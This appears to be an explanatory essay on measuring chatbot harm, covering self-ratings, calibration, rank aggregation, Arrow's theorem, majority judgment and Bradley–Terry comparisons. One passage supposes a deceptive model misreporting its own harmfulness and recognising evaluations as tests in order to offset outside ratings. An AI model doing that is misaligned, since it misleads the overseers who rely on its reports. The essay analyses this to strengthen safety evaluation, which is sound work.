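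The models' self-ratings were very consistent, but their average correlation with people's ratings was only 0.09. People and LLM judges agreed much better, with an average correlation of 0.51. People could reliably tell cautious models from less cautious ones, but their ratings of caution had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-ratings. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, though self-rated verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote. With 25 models, the estimate for any single trait is imprecise.

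Models can also change how they describe themselves without changing what they do. In *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), models instructed to be agreeable rated themselves as much more agreeable, but the instruction had no detectable effect on how often they gave up an answer to match a user's opinion.

In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) look for the source of such differences in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In 62 of 67 pairs of models, the version after post-training described itself as warmer and more absorbed in things. In a separate group of 41 models, the quarter least willing to claim distress or flaws scored 0.19 out of 1 on distress when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a typical person. This shows that a low self-rating can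 come from a restriction on first-person claims rather than an inability to give a higher one. It doesn't show that the models were hiding distress, since typical people do feel some.

These results don't necessarily contradict the correlation of 0.79 for the GPT-4.1 models, because the comparisons differ. The GPT-4.1 models were versions of one family before and after large changes in behaviour. Contreras compared models from 17 developers, each with its own way of training models to describe themselves. Self-ratings may therefore be better for detecting changes in a particular model than for ranking different companies' models, although they can miss large changes, as the Qwen results show.

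### Confidence that can be checked

A tester can check a model's stated confidence against its accuracy. If only 60% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Percentage points are equal steps here because they measure the proportion of correct answers. Han and colleagues used this comparison to measure honesty, and also asked the model for its confidence a second time to check for consistency.

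A tester can also reward accuracy. Under a common rule, the penalty is the squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected penalty is

0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p²,

which is lowest when p is 0.6. No similar rule exists for a harmfulness rating of 3 out of 10, because no outcome would make it right or wrong.

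The solution may be to ask the model for a prediction instead of a rating of its own traits. For example, a tester could ask for the probability that its reply to a given prompt will get a 4 or 5 from a named judge. Weckauff and colleagues tried something similar by asking their fine-tuned models to predict the judge's score before replying. The predictions were too high for replies that turned out harmless and too low for harmful ones, and showing the models their replies helped only modestly. As with LLM judges, some of this pull towards the middle is unavoidable, but a tester could measure the errors and correct for them.

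Stating a self-report as a percentage doesn't make it checkable. In *Claude Opus 5*, the newsletter writer thezvi discusses the model's estimate of the probability that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake. The estimate was 41% for Opus 5, compared with 24% for Mythos. After Anthropic gave Opus 5 internal documents, including a draft of its system card, its estimate fell to between 15% and 35%. The estimate therefore depends on what the model has read, but nobody can say which figure was closer to the truth.

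### Self-ratings in system cards

In its welfare interviews, Anthropic asks models for ratings that nobody can check against an outcome. According to *Section 5*, a page of online notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the model rated its sentiment "mildly negative" in 43.2% of cases. In 83% of interviews, its answers included a warning that training might have made its self-reports unreliable. Its answers were more consistent than those of earlier models, but that doesn't show they are reliable, because training could produce the same misleading answer every time.

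*Model Welfare*, another page of such notes, summarises self-ratings by seven Claude versions on 18 topics. Most ratings were between 3 and 5, and the lowest were for the retirement of models and their lack of input on successors. One version's ranking of the topics is easier to interpret than a difference between versions, because new training could have changed the thresholds between ratings. Even the ranking could reflect which complaints training made acceptable.

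### Adding self-ratings to outside ratings

Averaging a judge's rating with a self-rating makes sense only if both describe the same replies on a common scale. One way is to have the model predict the judge's scores and then correct the predictions using replies that people have rated. The self-rating must also add information. To check this, the tester can predict how harmful new models are from the outside ratings alone, then see whether including the self-ratings makes the predictions more accurate. The new models should be trained by different methods, since a correction that worked for the trivia models could fail for the models trained on legal advice.

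Averaging a model's self-rating with a judge's rating can make the result worse, even when both use the same scale. Suppose the judge's errors have variance v. If the self-rating's errors have the same variance and are independent of the judge's, the average has an error variance of v/2. If the variances are equal but the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average's error variance is 0.9v, so the self-rating adds very little. If the errors are independent but the self-rating's are typically twice as large, the average's error variance is 1.25v, which is worse than using the judge alone.

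LLM judges may make the same errors as models rating themselves. For how responsive and engaging models were, Contreras found that self-ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. This suggests that judges and self-ratings share a bias, but 25 models are too few to establish it. In the study by Vaugrante and colleagues, the judge, GPT-4.1, was also one of the 15 models and the starting point for four others. Human ratings of some of the replies would show whether the correlation of 0.79 depends on that overlap.

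A more basic objection is that a deceptive model can choose its rating. If a judge puts a model at 0.6 and the model rates itself 0, an equal-weight average gives it 0.3. Good results from models with no reason to conceal anything can't rule out such deception, and Vaugrante and colleagues accept that a strategic model may misreport. A question about a model's own harmfulness is also easy to recognise as a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

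The objection is much stronger against reassuring self-ratings than against alarming ones. Suppose that 80% of harmful models call themselves harmful when they answer candidly, and that 2% of harmless models do so by mistake. If every model is candid, a harmful model is 40 times as likely as a harmless one to answer "harmful", and about 0.2 times as likely to answer "harmless". Now suppose half of the harmful models always answer "harmless". The first ratio falls only to 20, but the second rises to about 0.6, so a reassuring answer is much weaker evidence of safety. A team could therefore investigate any model that rates itself as harmful, without letting a good self-rating offset a bad rating from anyone else.

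## Combining ranks instead of scores

People, LLM judges and models that rate themselves all use a scale in their own way, and correcting for this usually means estimating each rater's thresholds. A tester can avoid this by keeping only the order in which each rater puts the systems. Figure skating used this method for years. *Judge : Don't Vote!* (Balinski and Laraki) explains that judges gave skaters number marks, but officials used the marks only to work out each judge's ranking.

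Suppose three raters score systems A, B and C for harm from 1 to 5. The first rater gives them 1, 2 and 3, the second gives 3, 4 and 5, and the third gives 1, 2 and 5. All three raters rank A as the safest and C as the most harmful. Ranking removes any difference in scale use that preserves the order, including a single unusual threshold, which standardising can't remove. Ranking can't separate two systems that a rater put in the same category, and it doesn't remove real disagreements about harm.

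In the example, ranking also discards the fact that the third rater put C three categories above B, and that the second rater thought even the safest system was moderately harmful.

### Borda count and Kemeny ranking

The tester then needs a rule for combining the rankings. The Borda count gives a system one point for every system that a rater puts below it, and adds up the points over all raters. With three systems, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. Suppose five raters rank A, B and C for safety:

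| Number of raters | Safest | Second | Least safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2 × 1 = 2, so B wins. Yet three of the five raters consider A safer than B. Without C, A beats B by three points to two, although no rater has changed their ranking of A and B.

A Kemeny ranking is the order with the fewest disagreements, counting one each time a rater puts a pair of systems in the opposite order. Two raters disagree with the order A, B, C about A and B, none about B and C, and two about A and C, for a total of 4 disagreements. The order B, A, C has 5, B, C, A has 6, and the other three orders have at least 9. The Kemeny ranking therefore puts A first, and A stays first if C is removed.

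*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with colours instead of systems. The pattern matters there because the standard way of training chatbots on people's preferences effectively applies the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved.

It isn't obvious that A should win. A majority prefers it to B, but two raters think A is the least safe of the three, and nobody thinks that of B. *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007) describes a more formal argument for Borda by the mathematician Donald Saari. In its example, 41 of 81 judges prefer A to B. Thirty of the judges split evenly between the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each candidate comes first, second and third equally often in this group, so Saari treats it as a tie and removes it, along with a similar group of three. Of the remaining 48 judges,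 28 prefer B to A, and B is also Borda's winner. The argument depends on whether the group of 30 is really neutral, since 20 of its members prefer A to B.

Kemeny rankings are also harder to compute, because the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of systems. Three systems can be ordered in 6 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million. *Metritocracy* (2025) mentions a proposal by Colombo and colleagues to approximate Kemeny rankings with Borda. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), where language models ranked one another's answers, Kemeny rankings matched people's rankings better and more consistently than the other rules tried, including Borda.

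### Equal steps between ranks

The Borda count assumes that the step from third place to second is worth as much as the step from second to first. If first place earned x points instead of 2, A would have 3x points and B would have 2x + 3, so A would win for any x above 3. Adding or averaging ranks treats places in a ranking as cardinal quantities, just as averaging ratings does with categories on a scale.

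Pierre-Simon Laplace's justification for equal steps, summarised by Balinski and Laraki, assumes that each judge has a score in mind for every candidate but reports only the order. If the scores are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, three of them lie on average a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up, so the steps are equal. But this depends on the assumed distribution. If scores followed an exponential distribution, with high scores rarer than low ones, the top step would on average be twice the bottom one, and A and B would tie.

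Both assumptions may be far from true for a safety team. If two chatbots are almost equally safe and a third gives out weapon instructions, ranking them 1, 2 and 3 treats the gap between the first and second as equal to the gap between the second and third.

### Arrow's theorem

The reversal caused by C is an instance of a general problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options and at least two voters, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

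- It produces a consistent order for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every voter puts one option ahead of another, so does the combined order.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The combined order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two.

Borda violates the last condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Deciding each pair by majority vote satisfies it but can violate the first. If three raters give the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities put A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A.

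Kemeny always produces a consistent order, so it must sometimes violate independence too. In another of Condorcet's examples, 33 of 60 judges prefer A to B, 42 prefer B to C, and 35 prefer C to A. Any order overrules at least one of these majorities. Kemeny overrules the narrowest, which gives B, C, A. If C is removed, however, A ranks above B by 33 votes to 27.

Before Vlascenko performed at the 1997 European men's figure skating championship, Zagorodniuk was second and Candeloro third. Vlascenko finished sixth, but his performance made the other two swap places. The scoring rule was based on each skater's median place in the judges' rankings, so replacing average ranks with median ranks doesn't prevent such reversals.

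AI benchmarks run into the same problem when they combine several measures. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as voters, using data on language models tested on 57 subjects, from formal logic to world history. In 51 subjects, some set of three measures produced a cycle of majorities. The paper also orders models by average rank, which gives the same order as mean win rate, a common benchmark statistic. In 44 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of two others. In world history, adding Llama-2, the least accurate of the 16 models, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. Because the paper searched for such cases, the counts show that cycles and reversals are easy to find, but they don't show that a typical choice of models and measures produces one.

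A safety index that ranks companies by average rank could show the same effect, and a company might gain from entering an extra model. In the five-rater example, B's developer would benefit from entering C.

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, but real rankings may be more orderly. Suppose chatbots can be lined up from most permissive to most cautious, and each rater likes a chatbot less the further it is from their ideal point on that line. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and with an odd number of raters and no ties, majority votes on pairs never form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. A safety team can run the same check before choosing a rule. But the five raters in the example also have single-peaked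 preferences, with the systems in the order A, B, C, so this structure protects majority voting but not Borda.

### Medians and majority judgment

Balinski and Laraki instead conclude from Arrow's theorem that raters should give grades rather than rankings. In their method, majority judgment, a system's grade is its median rating, or the worse of the two middle ratings if the number of ratings is even. To break a tie, the tester removes one median rating from each system and compares the new medians, repeating this until they differ.

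Suppose five raters score two systems on a scale where 5 is safe. System H gets 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and system J gets 5, 4, 4, 4 and 1. Both medians are 4. Removing one 4 from each leaves 5, 5, 3 and 2 for H and 5, 4, 4 and 1 for J. The lower of the two middle ratings is now 3 for H and 4 for J, so J wins, although it has the lowest single rating and the lower average.

The order of two systems depends only on their own ratings, so adding a third system can't reverse it. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the raters supply grades, not only rankings. But the grades have to mean the same thing to every rater. Balinski and Laraki study rules that compute a system's grade from its own ratings and treat all raters alike. They prove that, with a few further conditions, the only such rules that give consistent results under every relabelling of a shared scale are those that pick a fixed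 place in the order of ratings, such as the median or the second-worst. No such rule gives consistent results if each rater can relabel the scale differently.

Balinski and Laraki accept that finding a common scale is an open question in general. In a wine competition where 60 judges used five verbal grades from "Mediocre" to "Excellent", 97% of the grades fell into only three categories. The evidence on raters of hate speech and of AI-generated images suggests that a safety team can't assume its raters share thresholds.

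Majority judgment is easier to justify when raters might exaggerate. Balinski and Laraki examined the marks that nine judges gave the six leading skaters in a 2001 contest. If average marks had decided the result, any one judge could have obtained the order she wanted by changing her marks while keeping her own ranking of the skaters the same. Under majority judgment, a rater whose score is already above the median can't raise the median by giving a higher score. This could matter when experts have a stake in the companies they grade.

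### The chance that one rating exceeds another

Another way to compare two systems without adding up category numbers is to draw one rating at random from each and check which is higher. Cliff's delta is the probability that the first system's rating is higher minus the probability that it is lower. It runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't change if the categories are given different numbers in the same order. RDocumentation's *orddom* (2013), the manual for a statistics package, also lists Vargha and Delaney's A, which counts a tie as half a win and equals (delta + 1)/2.

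The averages of the invented systems E and G changed order when the label of category 5 rose from 5 to 10. A randomly chosen rating of E is more harmful than a randomly chosen rating of G 31% of the time and less harmful 23% of the time, so delta is 0.08 and E looks slightly worse. G has twice as many ratings of 5, but delta treats a 5 against a 4 the same as a 5 against a 1.

Relabelling the whole scale does not affect ranks, but differences between raters can distort them. In the earlier example of unbalanced assignment, both raters scored A a full point safer than B, but the strict rater supplied most of A's ratings. As a result, a random rating of A is higher than a random rating of B only 36% of the time and lower 64% of the time. Turning the pooled ratings into ranks would not fix this. The tester has to compare each rater's score for A with the same rater's score for B, and A then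 scores higher in every comparison.

| Method | What it uses | Do raters need the same thresholds? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median and majority judgment | Ratings from all raters together | Yes |
| Borda count and Kemeny ranking | Each rater's order of the systems | No |
| Cliff's delta on pooled ratings | Pairs of ratings from any raters | Yes |
| Cliff's delta within each rater | Pairs of ratings from the same rater | No |

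The methods that don't need shared thresholds do need raters who have judged more than one system.

Cliff's delta can also produce a cycle. Suppose system A always gets a 3, B gets a 2 in 60% of cases and a 5 in the rest, and C gets a 4 in 60% of cases and a 1 in the rest. If we draw one rating at random from each system, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time.

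### Rank tests and t tests

The usual rank test for two separate groups, the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon or rank-sum test, ranks all the ratings together and compares the groups' average ranks. de Winter and Dodou (2010), in *Five-Point Likert Items*, point out that many researchers mistake it for a test of medians. They compared it with the t test by simulating answers to five-point questions from 14 distributions, some crowded at one end of the scale and others with several peaks. They drew 10,000 pairs of samples for each of 98 combinations.

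The two tests were usually about equally likely to detect a difference, with their chances more than 10 percentage points apart for only a few of the combinations. When both samples came from the same distribution, neither test reported a difference in more than 8% of cases, against a target of 5%. This result doesn't cover groups with equal averages but different spreads, where the threshold models predicted false alarms.

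The rank test did better when ratings clustered at one end or in the middle of the scale, and clustering at one end is common in safety data. In one case with 200 ratings per group, the t test missed the difference in 71% of samples and the rank test missed it in 9%. The averages were 0.16 apart, but a random rating from the first group was higher than a random one from the second 49% of the time and lower 30% of the time.

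The t test did better when one group's ratings lay mostly at the two extremes. When the other group's ratings were mostly 4s and 5s, and each group had ten ratings, the t test missed the difference in 48% of samples and the rank test missed it in 69%. Ranking shrinks the gap between the extremes, so it can hide the difference between a chatbot that is reliably good and one that is either excellent or terrible.

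Neither test is much help when one group has more ratings at both ends of the scale. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example in which 100 marines and 100 students rate how often they feel sad. Both tests would find the students sadder, although 30 marines and only 20 students are always sad. Schnuerch and colleagues recommend testing first whether one group dominates the other, and comparing averages or ranks only if it does.

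Some rank tests still depend on the distances between categories, which ranking is meant to avoid. Syiem and Velloso criticise the signed-rank and Quade tests, which subtract ratings before ranking, and the aligned rank transform, which researchers use to study several factors at once. The transform subtracts averages of the original ratings before ranking, so its result depends on the numbers assigned to the categories. It accounted for 60 of the 257 tests of several groups or factors in their sample of papers. The Friedman test avoids this problem by ranking each rater's scores for all the systems and then comparing the average ranks. It doesn't require equal steps between categories or shared thresholds, but its average ranks put the systems in the same order as a Borda count, so a third system can still affect the order of two others.

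### Rare catastrophes

A chatbot that gives catastrophic replies to 10% of prompts can have the same median rating as one that never does. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), the median stays at 1 as long as more than half of the ratings are 1s. Here are two more invented systems with 100 rated replies each:

| System | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 5 | Median | Mean, labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
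| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 90 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Y | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |

Majority judgment breaks the tie in favour of X. After the tester removes 20 ratings of 1 from each system, the worse of Y's two middle ratings is a 2, while the worse of X's is still a 1. *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) describes an alternative called typical judgment, which adds the share of ratings better than the median and subtracts the share that are worse. X loses 0.10 and Y loses 0.40, so X wins again. Cliff's delta also favours X, because a random rating of Y is more harmful than a random rating of X 36% of the time and less harmful only 10% of the time.

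The ordinary average at least gives the two systems the same score, and any higher number for category 5 would give X the worse score. For this purpose, a rank-based method can be worse than the average it replaces. A team that uses one should also publish the share of replies rated 5.

The result depends on what the raters rank. If they compare replies one prompt at a time, X wins most of the comparisons that aren't ties. If they read all 100 replies from each system and then rank the systems, they can decide that ten catastrophes outweigh forty minor lapses, and a Borda count or Kemeny ranking will reflect that decision.

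The median can also hide a harm that only one rater recognises. The joke that Elif rated 4 and nine other people rated 1 has a median of 1. *Selecting medical research data platforms for translational biomedical research* favours the median because it plays down features that only one of five partner institutions cares about strongly. That seems sensible for choosing a database, but less sensible when the lone rater may have noticed a real danger.

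### The safest of several unsafe systems

Rankings also don't show how safe any system is in absolute terms. If every system gives out weapon instructions, one of them still ranks first. If every developer halves its system's harmful replies, the rankings may not change. The average rank of three systems is always 2, so a team can't use it to tell whether the field is becoming safer.

One remedy is to have raters draw a line in their rankings between the systems they consider safe enough to release and the rest. A rater might put B above the line and A and C below it. The team could then report how many raters put each system above the line and see when no system passed. But each rater decides where to draw the line, so this brings back the differences in strictness that ranking was supposed to remove.

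## Pairwise comparison models

Combining rankings discards the distances between systems, but repeated pairwise comparisons can recover something like them. In each comparison, a rater sees two systems' replies to the same prompt and picks the safer one. Like a ranking, this choice doesn't depend on how strict she is. Raters should disagree more often about two systems that are almost equally safe than about two that are far apart, so statistical models can convert the systems' win rates into scores.

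### From noisy impressions to win rates

Let a and b be the positions of systems A and B on a latent scale of safety. A rater's impression of a reply is the system's position plus random noise, because replies and her attention both vary. She picks A's reply unless the noise for B exceeds the noise for A by more than a − b.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed in 1927 that the noise follows a bell curve. If the noise in each impression is independent and has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of σ√2, and

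P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / (σ√2)).

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model of 1952 corresponds to a logistic curve for the difference instead:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

This is the Rasch formula from the HarmBench analysis, with a second system in place of the request. The gap a − b is the logarithm of the odds that A wins. If A wins 70% of the time, the odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 and the gap is 0.85.

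Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, express the same gap in other units. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the usual formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore multiplies the odds by 10, and a 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(2.33), or about 147 points. In chess, ratings change after every game. With an update factor of 20, a player who leads by 147 points gains 20 × 0.3 = 6 points for a win and loses 14 for a defeat. Updating after each game suits people, whose skill changes, but it makes the ratings depend on the order of the games. If the systems being tested stay the same, a tester can fit all the comparisons at once. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous chatbots answered better, ranks chatbots by a rescaled Bradley–Terry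 score, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains.

### Where the equal steps come from

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats a third system, C, 70% of the time. The gaps add up to 1.69, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 85%. If the difference in noise were spread evenly over a range, the prediction would be 90%.

All these models treat the step from C to B as equal to the step from B to A. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) gives their general form, in which the win rate is an increasing function of the difference between two scores, so equal win rates mean equal gaps whatever the function is. But if impressions of dangerous systems were noisier than impressions of safe ones, two 70% win rates would represent different gaps in safety.

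A tester can check this assumption, unlike the assumption of equal steps in an average of ratings. She can have raters compare A with C directly. If A wins only 75% of the time, the direct gap is 1.10 instead of 1.69, and no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three pairs.

She can also test the general form without choosing a function. Under that form, if A beats B at least as often as D beats E, and B beats C at least as often as E beats F, then A must beat C at least as often as D beats F. This resembles the double cancellation condition in conjoint measurement.

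In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the Bradley–Terry prediction on 1.8 million Arena votes covering 129 models. For each pair of models, they compared the log-odds in direct votes with the log-odds implied by both models' results against shared opponents. If Bradley–Terry holds, the direct figure should rise by 1 for every rise of 1 in the implied figure. It rose by 0.99 for unrelated models, 1.28 for different versions of one model, and 1.23 for different sizes of model from the same generation. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes that weren't ties, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

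Thurstone's model can explain this. If two versions write similar replies, they share much of their noise, which cancels in a direct comparison. When the noise terms have correlation ρ, their difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)), so a positive correlation makes the same gap easier to detect. In their main analysis, Bakshi and colleagues estimated that the log-odds between versions were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47, if the noise for unrelated models is uncorrelated, and it raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%.

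Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. The correction matters more when a safety team compares an update with the version it replaces, because the measured improvement depends on whether the team compares the two directly or through other systems.

Other evidence against the Bradley–Terry model is harder to interpret. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that a statistical test rejected the model on every real-world set of game results examined. With enough data, such a test will reject a model even when its errors are too small to matter, so the size of the errors is more informative.

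Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, point out that researchers rarely check whether score differences add up. They also prove that their tests can't detect a failure unless the comparisons form a loop. A team that compares every system only with one baseline can calculate scores for all of them, but can't check whether those scores predict how the systems would compare with each other.

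### Intransitive judgements

The most serious failure is a cycle like those majority votes can produce, because no set of scores can fit it. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found one in human votes from Chatbot Arena, among the older models RWKV-4-Raven-14B, chatglm-6b and gpt4all-13b-snoozy.

Some cycles are only noise. If three systems are equally good and chance decides each majority, a cycle appears a quarter of the time. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of which films language models prefer, checks for this by comparing the proportion of cycles in the data with the proportion in results simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry model, using the same number of comparisons for each pair. Only a higher proportion in the data suggests that the preferences themselves are intransitive.

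Xu and colleagues looked for intransitive verdicts on individual prompts by having LLM judges compare the answers of four trios of models. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when all three models were similar in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gave intransitive verdicts on 21% to 23% of prompts, regardless of the trio.

Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts left no cycles among 20 models. But the gap between models A and C still didn't equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, and when models were ranked by their win rate against a single baseline, the order depended on the baseline. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964.

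Transitive verdicts can be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always chose the longer reply would never produce a cycle. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, asking judges to reason before comparing two replies made their verdicts more accurate but less transitive.

If every pair of systems is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank them by total wins, as a Borda count does. Adding a system can therefore reverse the order of two others when the model doesn't fit the data.

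### What the gap measures

A Bradley–Terry gap measures how consistently raters prefer one system to another. In one hypothetical comparison, a system makes a trivial spelling mistake in every reply, so raters choose its rival 99% of the time. In another, a system fails catastrophically on 5% of prompts. Raters always prefer its rival on those prompts and choose each system half the time on the rest, so the rival's win rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 52.5%.

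| Fault | Rival's win rate | Gap in log-odds | Gap in Elo points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial mistake, noticed 99% of the time | 99% | 4.60 | 798 |
| Catastrophic failure on 5% of prompts | 52.5% | 0.10 | 17 |

The spelling mistake produces a gap 46 times as large as the catastrophic failure does. Both figures correctly describe what raters chose, and more comparisons would only make the estimates more precise. Equal gaps on this scale mean that raters can tell the two systems in each pair apart equally reliably, but the raters' choices don't show that equal gaps represent equal amounts of harm.

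Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make a similar argument about training. If people almost always prefer a reply without an obvious spelling error, and almost always prefer accurate health information to dangerous medical advice, the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements the same importance. They prove that no training method based only on choices between replies can always find the model a developer would most prefer, because those choices don't show which prompts matter most.

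Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better reply. Five people gave more than 25,000 such amounts and said this took 6% to 10% longer than choosing a reply. Predictions of new amounts had a squared error 56% smaller when they were based on earlier amounts than when they were based on choices. Some advantage is unsurprising, since only the first method used amounts of money, but the result suggests that choices alone contain little information about strength of preference.

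Money gives the scale a unit, although nobody actually paid. The researchers also divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which removed differences in how much people cared overall. A further problem for safety is that the person who rates a reply about weapons is usually not the person it would harm. The losses for each category described earlier may better express how much worse one outcome is than another.

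### The missing zero point

The zero of a Bradley–Terry scale is arbitrary, as it is in the ordered-probit model. Katoch and colleagues note that a comparison can show that one answer is better but not that "both are bad".

A safety team could give the scores a reference point by storing some replies that experts consider barely acceptable and including these anchors in the comparisons every year. A system that beats them 30% of the time scores 0.85 below them on the log-odds scale. The anchors also link different years' scores, provided that raters' priorities don't change. They should cover a range of harm, because a system that beats an anchor every time has no finite score relative to it.

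Another remedy is to collect absolute ratings as well. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had experts both rate and compare Chinese paintings. They used paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on as anchors, and converted each painting's position q from the comparisons into a score between 1 and 5:

score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(mq + k)).

They chose m and k to fit the anchors' average ratings. Two ways of estimating the positions, one based on Elo and the other on Bradley–Terry, then gave nearly the same scores, with an average difference of 0.157 points. Without the anchors, the average difference rose to 0.282 points.

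The anchors don't turn this into an interval scale of quality, because their average ratings still depend on the category labels.

Katoch and colleagues combine comparisons and ratings in one model. A system's latent position determines both its chance of winning a comparison and its chance of receiving each rating, with separate terms for the judges' biases. The tester has to decide how much weight to give each kind of data. A simpler option is to let raters mark both replies as unacceptable, though this has the same drawback as drawing a line in a ranking.

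### Ties

Many comparisons end in a tie. Win, tie and loss are three ordered categories, so the ordered-logit model that Maia Polo and colleagues apply to ratings works for them too. Suppose A's true lead is 0.85 and a rater calls a tie when her impressions of the two systems differ by less than 0.5. A then wins 59% of comparisons, loses 21% and ties 21%. Dropping the ties gives an estimated lead of 1.05, and counting each tie as half a win gives 0.80.

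How testers handle ties can affect the results. When Bakshi and colleagues dropped ties, votes between versions of a model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry implied, compared with 1.19 times when they counted ties as half wins. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 35% of votes between unrelated models, so discarding ties removes a larger share of the data from the comparisons that developers care about most.

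In a pairwise safety test, a tie between two harmless replies looks the same as a tie between two dangerous ones unless raters record which it is.

### Position, family and uneven sampling

Pairwise comparisons remove the effect of rater strictness but add biases of their own. Katoch and colleagues add terms to the Bradley–Terry gap for the answers' order, their length and whether a model comes from the judge's own family. On MT-Bench, they estimated that GPT-4 favoured the second answer by 0.165, enough to win 54% of comparisons between equally good answers. They estimated the advantage for its own family at 0.411, enough to win 60%, but gave no confidence interval for that figure. Distinguishing favouritism from better answers requires verdicts from people or from judges in other families.

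Wang and colleagues found the opposite position bias in GPT-4o, which favoured the first reply. A tester can show each pair in both orders and average the verdicts. When Xu and colleagues used a single random order instead, a few cycles appeared even in the averages over all prompts.

Position bias distorts scores more when models don't appear equally often in each position. On MT-Bench, claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while llama-13b mostly appeared first. A score that ignored position would therefore have included some of the judge's bias towards the second answer.

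Uneven sampling also distorts plain win rates, because a system compared mostly with weak opponents wins more often. Bradley–Terry scores correct for opponents' strength, but only if the model fits the data. For example, if closely related systems produce more lopsided results than unrelated ones, a system's score depends partly on how many of its relatives it was compared with.

### The number of comparisons

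With 100 comparisons and a 70% win rate, the standard error of the gap is 1/√(100 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.22. The 95% interval is about 0.4 to 1.3, or 73 to 221 Elo points. A tester would need about 3,100 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the 52.5% win rate in the example of catastrophic failure. Reading 100 of the failing system's replies would give the tester a 99% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe.

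The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of items. Twenty systems make 190 pairs, and 4,100 transcripts make 8.4 million. A tester can skip many of these pairs if the rest still connect all the items. Zhao and colleagues compared only half of the possible pairs of paintings, and a check suggested that the resulting scores would have a rank correlation of 0.986 with scores from all the pairs.

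Choosing pairs as the results come in reduces the number of comparisons further. Xu and colleagues place a new model by repeatedly comparing it with models close to its current estimated score. On a leaderboard of 20, this takes comparisons with about 5 models instead of all 20. This relies on transitivity, since the new model is never compared with most of the others.

### Best–worst scaling

Best–worst scaling, which the marketing researcher Jordan Louviere developed in the late 1980s, is another way to get more information from each judgement. A rater sees several items, often four, and picks the two at the extremes, such as the most and least harmful. If she picks W as the most harmful of replies W, X, Y and Z, and Z as the least, her two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of X and Y unknown.

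The simplest score for a reply is the number of times raters called it the most harmful, minus the number of times they called it the least harmful, divided by the number of sets it appeared in. If raters called a reply the most harmful in five of its eight sets and the least harmful in one, it scores (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. If each of 100 replies appears in eight sets of four, raters judge 200 sets, and their choices show which reply is more harmful in up to 1,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

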